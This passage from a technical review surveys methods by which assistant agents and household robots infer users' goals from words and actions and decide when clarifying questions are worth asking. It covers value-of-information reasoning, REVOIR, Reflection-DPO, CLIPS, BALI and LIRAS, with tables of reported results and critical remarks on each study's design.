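If the question doesn't help enough, the program uses the teacher's action as the example instead, or skips the step if the student assigns a much lower probability to that action than to its own. The program skips the question when the student already assigns a higher probability to the teacher's action than to its own.

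Each example pairs the better choice with what the student originally did. *Direct preference optimization*, the "DPO" in the name, then adjusts the student's weights to make the better choice more probable relative to the other, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Unlike standard RLHF, it doesn't need a separate reward model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the better choices alone reached only 34.9%.

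The training data came from 192 breakfasts, 16 for each of 12 users, which yielded about 5,000 examples, about 37% of them questions. The researchers kept the other four users for testing, and repeated the experiment with different groups of four.

On these unseen users, Reflection-DPO satisfied 42.9% of preferences. ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes out a thought before each action, satisfied 36.8%, so training gained 6.1 points. Reflection-DPO scored almost the same on users in the training set, at 44.1%, so the model had learned a general habit of asking rather than the tastes of particular people. Unlike the untrained models, it also asked more questions when more preferences applied.

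But it asked 9.5 questions per breakfast, four or five more than there were preferences to discover, because the training doesn't penalise questions. An agent that had to ask before every action did better still, at 50.8%, but it asked 22 questions, some of them about things it could have checked itself.

### What an answer is worth

Reflection-DPO evaluates a question in hindsight, when the program already knows what an informed agent would have done. A robot in someone's kitchen has to evaluate it beforehand. The usual tool is the *value of information*, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set it out for language-model agents. The value of acting on a belief $b$ is the expected reward of the best available action:

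$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_g b(g)\,U(g,a)$$

$U(g,a)$ is how good action $a$ is for a user with goal $g$. The value of a question $x$ is how much the answer $y$ should improve on this:

$$\text{VoI}(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where $b_y$ is the belief after the answer. The robot asks if this exceeds the cost of the question. The value itself is never negative for a robot that calculates correctly, since it can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway.

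The four cakes from before are again equally likely: ordinary chocolate, gluten-free chocolate, ordinary vanilla and ordinary lemon. The robot is in a shop and has to buy the flour now, and everything else is at home. The right flour is worth 10 points. Gluten-free flour for someone who doesn't need it is worth 6, because it is more expensive and makes a denser cake. Wheat flour for someone who can't eat it is worth 0. If the robot doesn't ask, its best choice is wheat flour, which earns 7.5 points on average.

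| Question | Information gain | Expected points after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you want chocolate?" | 1 bit | 9 | 1.5 |
| "Should it be gluten-free?" | 0.81 bits | 10 | 2.5 |
| "Do you want lemon?" | 0.81 bits | 8 | 0.5 |

The chocolate question is the most informative, but the gluten question is worth more. The lemon question provides exactly as much information as the gluten question but is worth a fifth as much, because its answer reveals little about the flour. If each question carried a 2-point penalty for the user, only the gluten question would be worth asking.

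Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the value of a question equals its expected information gain in the special case where the robot's only reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true goal. In that case, $V(b)$ equals $-H(b)$, the negative of the entropy. BED-LLM's criterion is therefore right for a robot whose job is to know the user's goal, but not necessarily for one that has to carry out a task such as buying flour.

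A question may not be worth asking even if its answer would change the outcome. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sweet factory that must choose a blend of ingredients. Its records contain an old price for glucose syrup. Using the true price lowers the best possible profit from \$3,250 to \$2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so the agent need not ask about it. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so the agent should ask for it.

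Value of information also explains why one confidence threshold can't suit every task. Dong and colleagues had models guess an animal, worth 1 point, or diagnose a disease, worth 10, with the same penalty per question. Their agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a fixed threshold had stopped. Across four kinds of task, their agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

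The agent did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. At the highest penalty tested, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. An agent that correctly calculated the value of asking would do no worse on average than one that stayed silent, so this agent must have overestimated how much the answers would help.

### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this calculation into an agent called REVOIR ("Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning"), which needs no training. The agent treats the conversation as an assistance game and uses an internal user model to predict the answers to its questions.

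REVOIR represents its belief as a set of weighted candidate goals, called *particles*. The researchers tested two versions on the breakfasts. The joint version uses six particles, each a complete profile. In the factored version, a language model lists 16 separate preferences, such as "avoids dairy" or "prefers butter over oil", and each has its own probability. Sixteen yes-or-no preferences allow 65,536 combinations, so this version can describe far more users. But it treats the preferences as independent, so it may include unlikely combinations, such as a user who avoids dairy and likes butter.

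To estimate the value of acting now, one prompt writes a plan for the breakfast, another predicts the state of the kitchen afterwards, and a third checks each preference against it. In the factored version, the expected score is

$$\bar{G} = \frac{\sum_m p_m \,\mathbf{1}[\text{preference } m \text{ satisfied}]}{\sum_m p_m\, \mathbf{1}[\text{preference } m \text{ satisfied or violated}]}$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that the user has preference $m$. If the plan satisfies "takes coffee black", at 0.9, and violates "avoids dairy", at 0.3, it scores 0.9 out of 1.2, or 0.75.

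To estimate the value of asking, the model proposes three questions. For each one, the factored version draws four imaginary users from its belief, and a language model answers as each user. REVOIR updates its belief after every imagined answer and estimates the new value of acting. It averages these values for each question, subtracts a penalty for asking it, and compares the best question with acting immediately. Once acting has the higher estimated value, it makes the breakfast without asking anything more.

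REVOIR assumes that it will act right after the next answer, so it undervalues questions that are only useful with a follow-up. For example, "Do you have any allergies?" is a poor question if the robot will start cooking after hearing "yes", without asking which foods to avoid.

### Why REVOIR scores replies in words

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do not use log-probabilities, as the 2024 role-play system does, because they are sensitive to typing errors and length. For example, if a language model associates careless typing with people who like sugary cereal, the reply "glutenfree pls" would count as evidence that the user likes sugary cereal. REVOIR avoids this problem by having a language model read the conversation and rate, from 0 to 10, how consistent the user's replies are with each candidate. This method also works with models that return only text.

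The program still has to convert each rating out of 10 into a likelihood. The joint version uses a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. Applied to the raw scores, a softmax would give a profile rated 9 about 55 times the weight of one rated 5. Halving the scores first would reduce that ratio to about 7, and nothing the user said determines which scaling is right.

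Like GOOD, REVOIR may count the same remark more than once. One version adds a new score to the old ones after each reply, but its prompt for separate preferences has the model consider everything the user has said so far. There were only about two questions per breakfast, so this probably did little harm.

### The two methods side by side

The table gives results for users whose profiles were in neither the training data nor the prompt. Every method used Llama 3.1 70B. The ranges for REVOIR cover two ways of updating the belief.

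| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, joint, no examples | 33.0–36.4% | 2.0–2.4 |
| REVOIR, factored, no examples | 49.5–51.0% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, joint, with example profiles | 48.0–50.2% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, factored, with example profiles | 55.8–56.0% | 1.9–2.0 |
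| Agent that has the profile | 65.5% | 0 |

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR, with example profiles in its prompt, satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for the trained model, Reflection-DPO, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The 59% is for users whose own profile was among the examples, so 56% is the fairer figure. It is 13 points above Reflection-DPO's 42.9%, or a little under one extra preference satisfied on a typical breakfast. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, still 7 points more than Reflection-DPO.

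The example profiles in REVOIR's prompt are also data, since they contain the true preferences of 12 users. Reflection-DPO learned from the same number of users through 192 breakfasts. REVOIR's result with examples therefore shows that a dozen profiles can be more useful in a prompt than as a source of training data. Only the version of REVOIR without examples shows that an agent can do well with no data about users.

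The comparison has other weaknesses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues copied the scores for Reflection-DPO and the other baselines from the 2025 paper, but they ran REVOIR on a changed version of the task. In the original, an agent can ask a question at any time. REVOIR has to finish asking before it starts cooking, so if it finds two kinds of nuts in a cupboard, it can't ask which to use. The researchers consider this a handicap, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* notes that theories of clarification predict that timing should matter. But the change may also have helped, because REVOIR starts cooking with a written list of likely preferences in its prompt and no further questions to think about. The experiments don't show how an agent would do in this set-up with no questions, or with the true profile, so it's hard to separate the benefit of the questions from that of the set-up.

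The value-of-information rule can't fully explain REVOIR's success either. The joint version used the same rule and asked about as many questions, yet without examples it did no better than ReAct, and the factored version was about 15 points ahead. Tracking preferences separately may account for this, but the factored prompt also includes a checklist, missing from the joint prompt, of nine things people care about at breakfast, among them cooking fat, toppings, portion size and dietary restrictions. Example profiles supply similar information, and they raised the joint version by 12 to 17 points but the factored one by only 5 to 7. Much of the factored version's advantage may therefore come from information about what sort of preferences to look for, which would fit GOOD's trouble with missing goals.

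REVOIR also seems to have stopped asking too early. Each question lowered its score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1, so it would have asked another if the expected gain was larger than that. But it stopped after about two questions, and left more preferences unmet than the agent that had the profile. One likely reason is that it simulates users from the preferences already on its list, so it can't easily predict the value of an answer that mentions something new.

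Finally, no people took part in the experiments. REVOIR's internal user model differed from the external simulator in the question-answering experiment, but on the breakfast tasks the same language model served as both, with almost identical prompts, which may have inflated REVOIR's results. Reflection-DPO had a similar advantage, because its training and test users came from the same simulator.

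REVOIR also did better in a further comparison, on question answering. The researchers adapted Reflection-DPO to that task and trained a small Llama model on 2,669 examples. It scored 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, while the same model scored 0.49 when it answered without asking any questions. They suggest that the training rewarded questions that made one reference answer more probable, which doesn't necessarily help the model write a good answer. The result is weak evidence against training in general, because the researchers built this version themselves as a competitor to their own method, but it does show that training for one task doesn't carry over easily to another.

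### Corrections instead of questions

A user can also correct a mistake right after the robot has acted. Suppose the robot buys wheat flour without asking, and there is a 25% chance that this is wrong. A correction loses $k$ points because the robot has to go back to the shop, but the user then gets the right flour. Acting at once therefore scores an average of $10 - 0.25k$ points. Asking the gluten question first scores 9.5, after a deduction of half a point for the question. The robot should therefore act first if a correction loses less than 2 points. This threshold is higher than the half point for a question because every user has to answer the question, but only those for whom the robot guessed wrong have to correct it. If the user notices only when the flour is in the batter, a correction loses many more points, and the robot should have asked.

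REVOIR includes this in the value of acting. It simulates a correction from each imaginary user and estimates how much better its second attempt would be. Since breakfasts in ADAPT end without corrections, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this part on ambiguous factual questions. For example, someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the right answer depends on which version of the film they mean. The assistant's first answer was final in one condition, while the simulated user could correct it in the other. The table shows the averages for a small Llama model.

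| Method | Questions when the answer was final | Questions when corrections were possible | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| REVOIR with information gain as its aim | 8.2 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Asking until the belief is certain enough | 3.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Of these methods, only REVOIR needed less of the user's help in total when corrections were possible. This was with a generous limit on message length; with the strictest limit, its total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. REVOIR interrupted the user less, but its answers were no better than ReAct's when corrections were possible, as both scored 0.57.

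These savings depend on users who notice mistakes and explain them. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants answer an agent's questions about planning tasks and accept or reject its plans. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. "That's wrong" is enough when the robot is choosing between two kinds of flour, but not when any of 16 preferences could be at fault. The corrections still helped, reducing the share of plans that could not work from 33% at the first attempt to 8% after at most two revisions.

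Corrections can also be mistaken. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), which tests agents on household tasks in text, points out that research on correcting robots normally assumes the guidance is useful. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), real people typed corrections like those a robot might get at home, and the system updated its learned reward after each one. But participants conveyed preferences the researchers had assigned, so they had no chance to change their minds or overlook a fault.

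### Inattentive users and human checks

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested what happens when the internal user model is wrong. In the question-answering task, they made the simulated user dismiss 20% of requests for clarification with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's internal model didn't allow for this. When the first answer was final, REVOIR still gave the most correct answers with both Llama models they tried. When they raised the share of dismissals in steps to 90% with the smaller model, REVOIR's accuracy held up, while ReAct's answers got visibly worse.

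This is a fairly easy test, because a dismissive reply contains no information and a language model can readily recognise it. A user who confidently gives the wrong answer, or who answers a slightly different question, would be harder to handle.

To check the simulator, members of the researchers' university read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, or 81%. People were satisfied in 74 of the 89, so a simulator that accepted every answer would have agreed with them slightly more often. For the experiment on corrections, the rejections matter most, and people agreed with only 8 of the simulator's 18. In six of the other ten, the human reader accepted an answer that conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore correct less than the simulated ones did. Zheng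 and colleagues' study also suggests this, since its participants accepted faulty recommendations after answering an assistant's questions.

The readers also compared pairs of answers to check the language-model judge. They had a preference in 57 of 96 pairs, and the judge's choice matched theirs in 41 of those. That is clearly better than chance, but the judge is too unreliable to rank methods whose correctness scores differ by only one or two hundredths, as many do.

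### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions and its answers didn't steadily improve. The researchers conclude that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose an answer, not to consider whether to ask a question.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question without asking for clarification, by listing the actors from four versions of the film. With answers like this, it outscored every method that asked questions. The scoring rules didn't penalise the extra names. Covering several possibilities has limited use in a kitchen, where a robot can buy both kinds of flour but can't expect the user to pay for two cakes, one made with each.

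Newer models do ask questions, but they are not much better at choosing what to ask about. Tang and colleagues gave agents 43 planning problems with some facts missing, and used optimisation software to calculate which facts would change the best plan. Many of the facts that mattered had a "twin", a similar-sounding fact that didn't affect the plan. In one problem, two vehicles each had a deadline for returning, but only one deadline affected the routes. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. This difference disappeared on the larger problems, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions per problem.

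Models also respond poorly to penalties for asking questions. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) told models that control a robot the penalty for each question, and raised it from 1 to 10. A sensible policy would have stopped asking at about 5.3. None of the models adjusted how often they asked to match the penalty, and Qwen asked every time at every penalty level.

Poor planning doesn't explain these results. When Tang and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol all the facts at the start, its plans were nearly perfect, with an average loss of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it had to ask for the facts, its first plan had a loss of 0.60.

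## Inferring goals from actions as well as words

People show what they want through their actions, often without meaning to, so a robot that asks poor questions can still learn by watching the people it works with. The woman who hasn't mentioned her allergy may hint at it by reaching for xanthan gum, a powder that holds gluten-free cakes together.

To use a person's action as evidence of their goal, the robot needs the probability that someone with a given goal would take that action. *Inverse planning* gets this probability from a planner, a program that searches for the most efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal. The robot runs the planner for every candidate goal, then compares the resulting plans with what the person did.

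### A planner for actions and a language model for words

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) combines inverse planning with a language model. In its maze game, a human and a robot work together so that the human can pick up one of four coloured gems. Each locked door needs a key of the same colour. An observer hears one instruction, watches the pair move and must infer which gem they are trying to get.

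The program treats the pair as a team with a single plan, so it doesn't have to reason about what each of them believes about the other. For each gem $g$, it calculates the lowest cost of reaching that gem from the current state $s$ if the next action is $a$. It then uses the noisily rational model of people, with low cost in place of high reward, to convert these costs into a probability $P(a \mid s, g)$ for each action. As before, $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the best action.

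Words need an extra step, because a plan consists mostly of moves such as "go up one square", which nobody would say aloud. The program keeps only the actions worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door, and writes them as a formal command. It gives the command to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, along with seven examples of commands and their English equivalents. It then reads off how probable the model finds the human's actual instruction $u$. Multiplying everything together gives the belief, once the program has scaled the results to add up to one:

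$$P(g \mid u, a_{1:T}) \propto P(g)\,P(u \mid \text{plan for } g)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

The language model's task is easier here than in the role-play scoring of 2024. It only has to predict how someone would phrase a request to unlock the blue door, not what someone who wants the yellow gem would say. The planner determines which gems would make that request useful.

Suppose the kitchen robot gives the gluten-free cake a probability of 11%, as before, and the woman says "could you pass me the flour?" A user with either goal might say this, so the probability stays at 11%. She then takes the xanthan gum when she could have taken the sugar. A gluten-free cake needs both, so under that goal each has a probability of 50%. An ordinary cake doesn't need the gum, and if taking it adds 3 to the cost and $\beta$ is 1, its probability under that goal is about 5%. The probability of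 the gluten-free cake rises to 57%. With $\beta = 2$ it would rise to 96%, so the conclusion depends heavily on how efficient the designers expect people to be.

Ying and colleagues showed 20 of these maze scenes to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. The program's estimates correlated closely with the average human judgment, at 0.97 with instructions and 0.93 without. The instruction mattered most at the start, when it raised the probability the program gave to the right gem from 25% to 64%. Halfway through, that probability was 55% without the instruction and 65% with it, and by the end it was close to 100% in both cases.

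### From watching to helping

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, turned the observer into an assistant called CLIPS, which uses the human's behaviour to interpret vague requests. If the human asks for "the red key" when there are three, only one may be useful for reaching the gem the human is heading towards. In another case, the human asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both.

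CLIPS updates its belief only on what the human does and says, because its own behaviour could mislead it. If a robot that had stood still so far counted this as part of the team's plan, it would infer that the human wants a gem that requires no help, and would keep standing still.

To choose an action, CLIPS calculates how much work each option would leave for the human and robot under each possible goal, then averages these amounts, weighted by the probability of each goal. The action step of the 2024 role-play system ignored the sizes of these probabilities. When the human asks CLIPS to open a red door and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both of the likely gems. But CLIPS never asks a question, because its calculation treats the uncertainty as if it would disappear after the next action, and so gives no value to finding out more.

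The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator. Each VirtualHome problem had 6 to 12 possible goals, such as setting a table for a certain number of people. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only words or only actions, with a "literal" assistant that carried out the instruction without considering the goal, and with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. In the table, precision is the share of the assistant's chosen actions that were right.

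| Method | Probability of true goal, maze | Probability of true goal, household | Precision, maze | Precision, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Literal assistant | – | – | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | 0.39 | – |
| People | 0.67 | – | 0.83 | – |

Actions alone barely beat chance in the maze, where a random guess would give each gem a probability of 0.25, but using them along with words improved the inferences a lot. In one household problem, the human puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The number of plates indicates how many forks and knives are needed, which the request leaves out. Across the household problems, the words-only version chose 96% of the actions it should have, but two in five of the actions it chose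 were wrong.

GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each scene and is now an old model, so its score is weak evidence of what current models could do. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, and the 100 people in the study only judged what the human in the scene wanted and how the robot should help. The researchers measured helpfulness with a simulated human who followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, which is an easier test than a real partner who plans badly.

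### Cooking with BALI

CLIPS needs a list of goals and a planner that can reach each of them. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) drops both requirements. Its system, BALI ("Bidirectional Action–Language Inference"), helps a person cook a dish that may be new to the robot. The person and the robot take turns, and the person can add preferences in words at any time.

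In the main example, a woman says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and boils water. Her words and her action each fit many dishes, but together they suggest pasta more than rice. The robot fetches pasta, and she adds it to the pot. She could still make several pasta dishes with the ingredients in the kitchen, and nothing she has done distinguishes between them, so the robot asks, "Do you want red or white sauce?" She answers "red". The robot fetches a tomato, she blends it, and the robot serves the meal.

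On each turn, a language model condenses the preferences and actions so far into a one-sentence summary. It then lists plausible dishes and scores how well each fits the evidence. Next, BALI builds a planning tree, whose branches are possible sequences of robot and human actions. A language model removes actions that don't fit the situation, and another scores the rest:

$$S(a) = \sum_{g} w_g F_g(a) + \sum_{l} w_l F_l(a)$$

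$F_g(a)$ is how relevant action $a$ is to dish $g$, and $F_l(a)$ is how relevant it is to a stated preference $l$, such as "healthy". The designers set the weights $w$. The robot adds up the scores along each branch, takes the first action of the best branch and builds a new tree on its next turn. Because the sum covers all the plausible dishes, the robot favours steps that several of them share, such as fetching pasta before it knows the sauce. This is the same kind of choice as opening the door that leads to two gems.

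### When to interrupt

BALI's rule for asking is meant to weigh the expected information against the interruption. The cost $C(t)$ is highest just after a question and falls in a straight line to a minimum. With $n$ candidate dishes, the robot asks if

$$H[P(g)] > C(t)\,\log n$$

where $H$ is the entropy of its belief. Since $\log n$ is the highest entropy that $n$ dishes can have, the rule amounts to asking when uncertainty, as a fraction of its maximum, exceeds the cost. Suppose the cost starts at 0.9 after a question and falls by 0.1 per turn. If four pasta dishes are equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the robot can ask at once. If one dish has 70% and the others 10% each, the fraction is 0.68, so the robot waits three turns, during which the human's actions may settle the matter.

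BALI decides whether to ask a question based on how uncertain the robot is, without considering how much the question would reduce that uncertainty. It picks the question with the highest expected information gain only after it has decided to ask, so it can interrupt even if none of its questions would help much.

It also assumes that every answer is equally likely when it compares questions, so it can choose a less informative one. Suppose red sauce has a probability of 90%, and white sauce and pesto have 5% each. Asking "Do you want red sauce?" gains 0.47 bits of information on average, and asking "Do you want pesto?" gains 0.29. But if the robot assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely, it calculates gains of 0.07 and 0.42, and asks about pesto.

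### Results from 967 simulated meals

Ghose and colleagues simulated a human who had one of 30 recipes in mind, stated two preferences and cooked without mistakes. The recipes averaged about 23 steps. The comparison included the 2024 role-play system by Ma and colleagues, a language model that simply chose the next action, and a version that saw actions but no preferences. None of the methods had the list of recipes. The table shows how many unnecessary steps the robot added and how often its best guess, or one of its best three, was right.

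| Method | Extra steps | Best guess right | One of three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| Role-play scoring (2024) | 13.4 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI, no questions | 4.9 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 3.1 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

Without questions, BALI's best guess was right only slightly more often than the role-play system's, but BALI made just over a third as many mistakes, so better goal inference can't explain most of the difference. A likelier reason is that BALI looks ahead and prefers steps that suit several dishes, while the role-play system in this comparison acted on its most probable goal and ignored what the human had already done. The results therefore support BALI as a whole more clearly than they support using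 actions as well as words to infer goals.

About two questions per meal raised the accuracy of the best guess by 18 to 21 points. (The researchers also report that, with questions, the last wrong guess came only 6–7% of the way through a meal. That would make the robot right at least 93% of the time, which doesn't fit the 75–79% in the table, unless the timing leaves out meals in which the robot never settled on the right dish.)

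They also ran three trials with a real robot arm and people from their research group. One person asked for "something healthy" and gathered vegetables that could have gone into several dishes. The robot asked whether she would use the pan or the bowl. When she answered "the bowl", it inferred that she was making a salad. The participants announced each action aloud, so the robot didn't have to recognise it on camera. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step.

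### Formal goals and written goals

CLIPS represents a goal as a condition that a program can test, such as three plates, three forks and three knives on the table. It writes these conditions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for describing objects, actions and goals. When the list of possible goals is short, the robot can calculate exactly how probable each one is under its model of the human, rather than estimate this from a sample of goals. A program can also check, before the robot acts, that the robot's plan reaches the goal.

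A written goal such as "a quick Italian dinner" covers far more than a formal goal but has no formal test. If the user wants a gluten-free meal, a language model has to infer that ordinary soy sauce is unsuitable because it contains wheat. A formal check would catch this every time, but only if someone had recorded the ingredients of soy sauce and included gluten in the notation. Otherwise, a robot that uses formal goals has the same problem as the arm that had no feature for its distance from a person.

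BALI's experiments suggest how much a formal list of goals helps. Using questions and the small model, the robot added 4.1 extra steps when it had to think of the dishes itself and 1.6 when it had the 30 recipes. The mistakes disappeared when the researchers also gave it a collection of ways to cook each recipe and a classifier trained on 300,000 action sequences, which is a lot of preparation for 30 dishes. However, the best guess was right less often with the list (64%) than without it (75%). These two figures may not be comparable, because without the list someone or something has to decide whether a free description such as "tomato pasta" counts as the right recipe.

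A language model can also replace the planner while the goals stay formal. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a building game where the human and the robot each see only one side of the structure they must build. For each of four possible views the human might have, a small OpenAI model predicts what the human would do, and another prompt compares the predictions with what happened. The language model thus serves as an internal user model that produces actions instead of speech. Ordinary code then checks that the robot's next move is physically possible.

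Five people finished in 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 when the robot did not infer goals, but the study was too small to settle whether the inference helped. The contrast was larger with a policy trained offline by playing with a simulated partner. That policy finished every game in five steps when paired with another policy of the same type, but four of the five people gave up on it in frustration.

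Replacing the planner with a language model also makes the robot depend on how well the model infers goals from actions. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, using standard planning problems with formal goals. They compared language models with a conventional program that counts how many of the steps required for each goal have already happened. The program included the right goal among its top choices 45% of the time after seeing 10% of the actions, and 99% of the time after seeing all of them. With the same additional evidence, GPT-4o barely improved, from 44% to 45%, while GPT-5.4 rose from 47% to 79%.

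GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight model that wrote several times as much text per problem, rose from 67% to 97%. Its early lead is partly misleading because, when it had little evidence, it named about five goals at once, while the program usually named one. The prompt also required the models to give their scores before explaining them, so models that don't reason privately first may do better with another prompt.

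### Writing the formal model on the spot

Inverse planning requires someone to write a formal model first, and a new kitchen would need a new model. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) have a language model write it. Their system, LIRAS, takes a plain-language description of a situation and a series of pictures of someone moving through it.

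Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, turns the description into PDDL code that defines the objects and what each action does. It then writes a model of the person, including their possible goals and what they can see, and converts each picture into the same notation, one grid square at a time. An inverse planning program then calculates the beliefs. Gemini generates the possibilities but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

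Unlike in CLIPS, the words here describe the rules of the situation, not the person's wishes. In one maze, someone walks towards a blue key. If each key works only once, the route suggests they want gem B. If keys are reusable, the same key also opens the way to gem A, and people judge the two gems about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment when the researchers changed that rule in the description, while the other models they tested still favoured gem B.

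The table shows how closely the systems' judgments correlated with people's on five of the nine measures. The scenes show a student looking for a food truck, an astronaut crossing different kinds of ground, and players in a maze. The last column shows results for a version that wrote the same formal model but had Gemini answer the questions directly from it.

| Judgment | LIRAS | OpenAI's o3 | LIRAS without inverse planning |
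|---|---|---|---|
| What the student believes | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| How much the astronaut values an object | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| How hard the ground is to cross | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Maze, ordinary keys | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Maze, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The last column is the most informative, since it shows that a correct description of the situation helped Gemini little without a program to calculate the answer. The comparison with o3 is closer, with o3 slightly ahead on three of the nine measures. Stronger models have appeared since.

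*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also automates the model, but without a planner. A language model selects which of a person's beliefs and goals matter, proposes values for them and estimates every probability. The program adds another belief or goal to the model only if the gain in certainty justifies the extra computing. This approach works on any story told in text, but aiming for certainty is risky because a model that leaves out the right explanation can also give a very certain answer. LIRAS has the advantage of producing code that a person can inspect.

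LIRAS keeps generating code until the program runs, but code that runs can still describe the wrong rules. It has also worked only in grid worlds, with instructions that listed every permitted action. A household robot would have to find out for itself that the oven holds only one tray. The researchers tested whether LIRAS interprets people as other people do, but not whether it can help anyone.

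### When actions mislead

Actions are weak evidence of a person's goal when different goals begin with the same steps. Pancakes and muffins both start with batter, so an observer who watches someone mix it learns little about which they want, but would know if the person told them.

Some actions suggest the wrong goal. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied this with a game in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. The goals are formal but numerous, since the blocks can spell between 145 and 807 words. Their program proposes a few words that would complete the letters already stacked, then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the person's moves. For example, if "ink" is in place, "pink" is a natural guess until the person puts a T on top of the P, which someone spelling "pink" would have no reason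 to do.

In some rounds, the person moved blocks only to reach others underneath, and those moves happened to suggest the wrong word. The program and the human participants both tended to keep such guesses too long, while exact inference over every possible word was less prone to this. A cook who takes out the milk to reach the dairy-free margarine behind it could mislead a kitchen robot in the same way. A robot that considers only a few possible goals is more likely to be misled, because the right goal may not be among them when the misleading action occurs.

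Inverse planning also makes errors when people act inefficiently. Ying and colleagues found in 2023 that their program's conclusions could change if the human stood idle for a few extra steps. Someone may also ask the robot to do a job they could do faster themselves, because they would rather sit down. CLIPS allows for this by using several sets of assumptions about how much effort each action takes, and it treats $\beta$ as uncertain instead of fixing it. These measures help with laziness and occasional slips, but not with a person who always starts with the wrong bowl out of habit.

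When a person's actions are ambiguous, a robot can create a situation that makes them clearer. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that looks for states in which people with different goals would act differently next. For example, it might finish the batter so that the person has to reach for either the frying pan or the muffin tin. The robot learns the goal without interrupting the person, but it needs a fixed list of goals and a collection of ways to reach each one.

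Words help even then. In the BALI experiments with known recipes, an earlier version of this method that inferred goals from actions alone added 2.1 steps per meal. BALI, which had the same kind of information about the recipes but also heard the person's preferences, added 0.1 steps without asking any questions.

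## Using goal descriptions in visual scenes and on physical robots

In most of the experiments so far, the robot read about its surroundings instead of seeing them. The AI2-THOR tests and ADAPT described the kitchen in text, and BALI's cooks announced each action aloud. A robot in a real kitchen has a camera image and perhaps a sentence such as "keep breakfast simple", neither of which specifies where to move its arm.

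### From a sentence to a movement

The robot first has to make the sentence more specific. "Simple" could mean toast instead of an omelette, or only one pan to wash. Then it has to find the bread and the toaster in the image, work out whether it can reach them, and put the steps in order. It also has to check the result of each step, because a slice of bread can fall on the floor. If there is no bread left, it has to choose another simple breakfast or ask the user.

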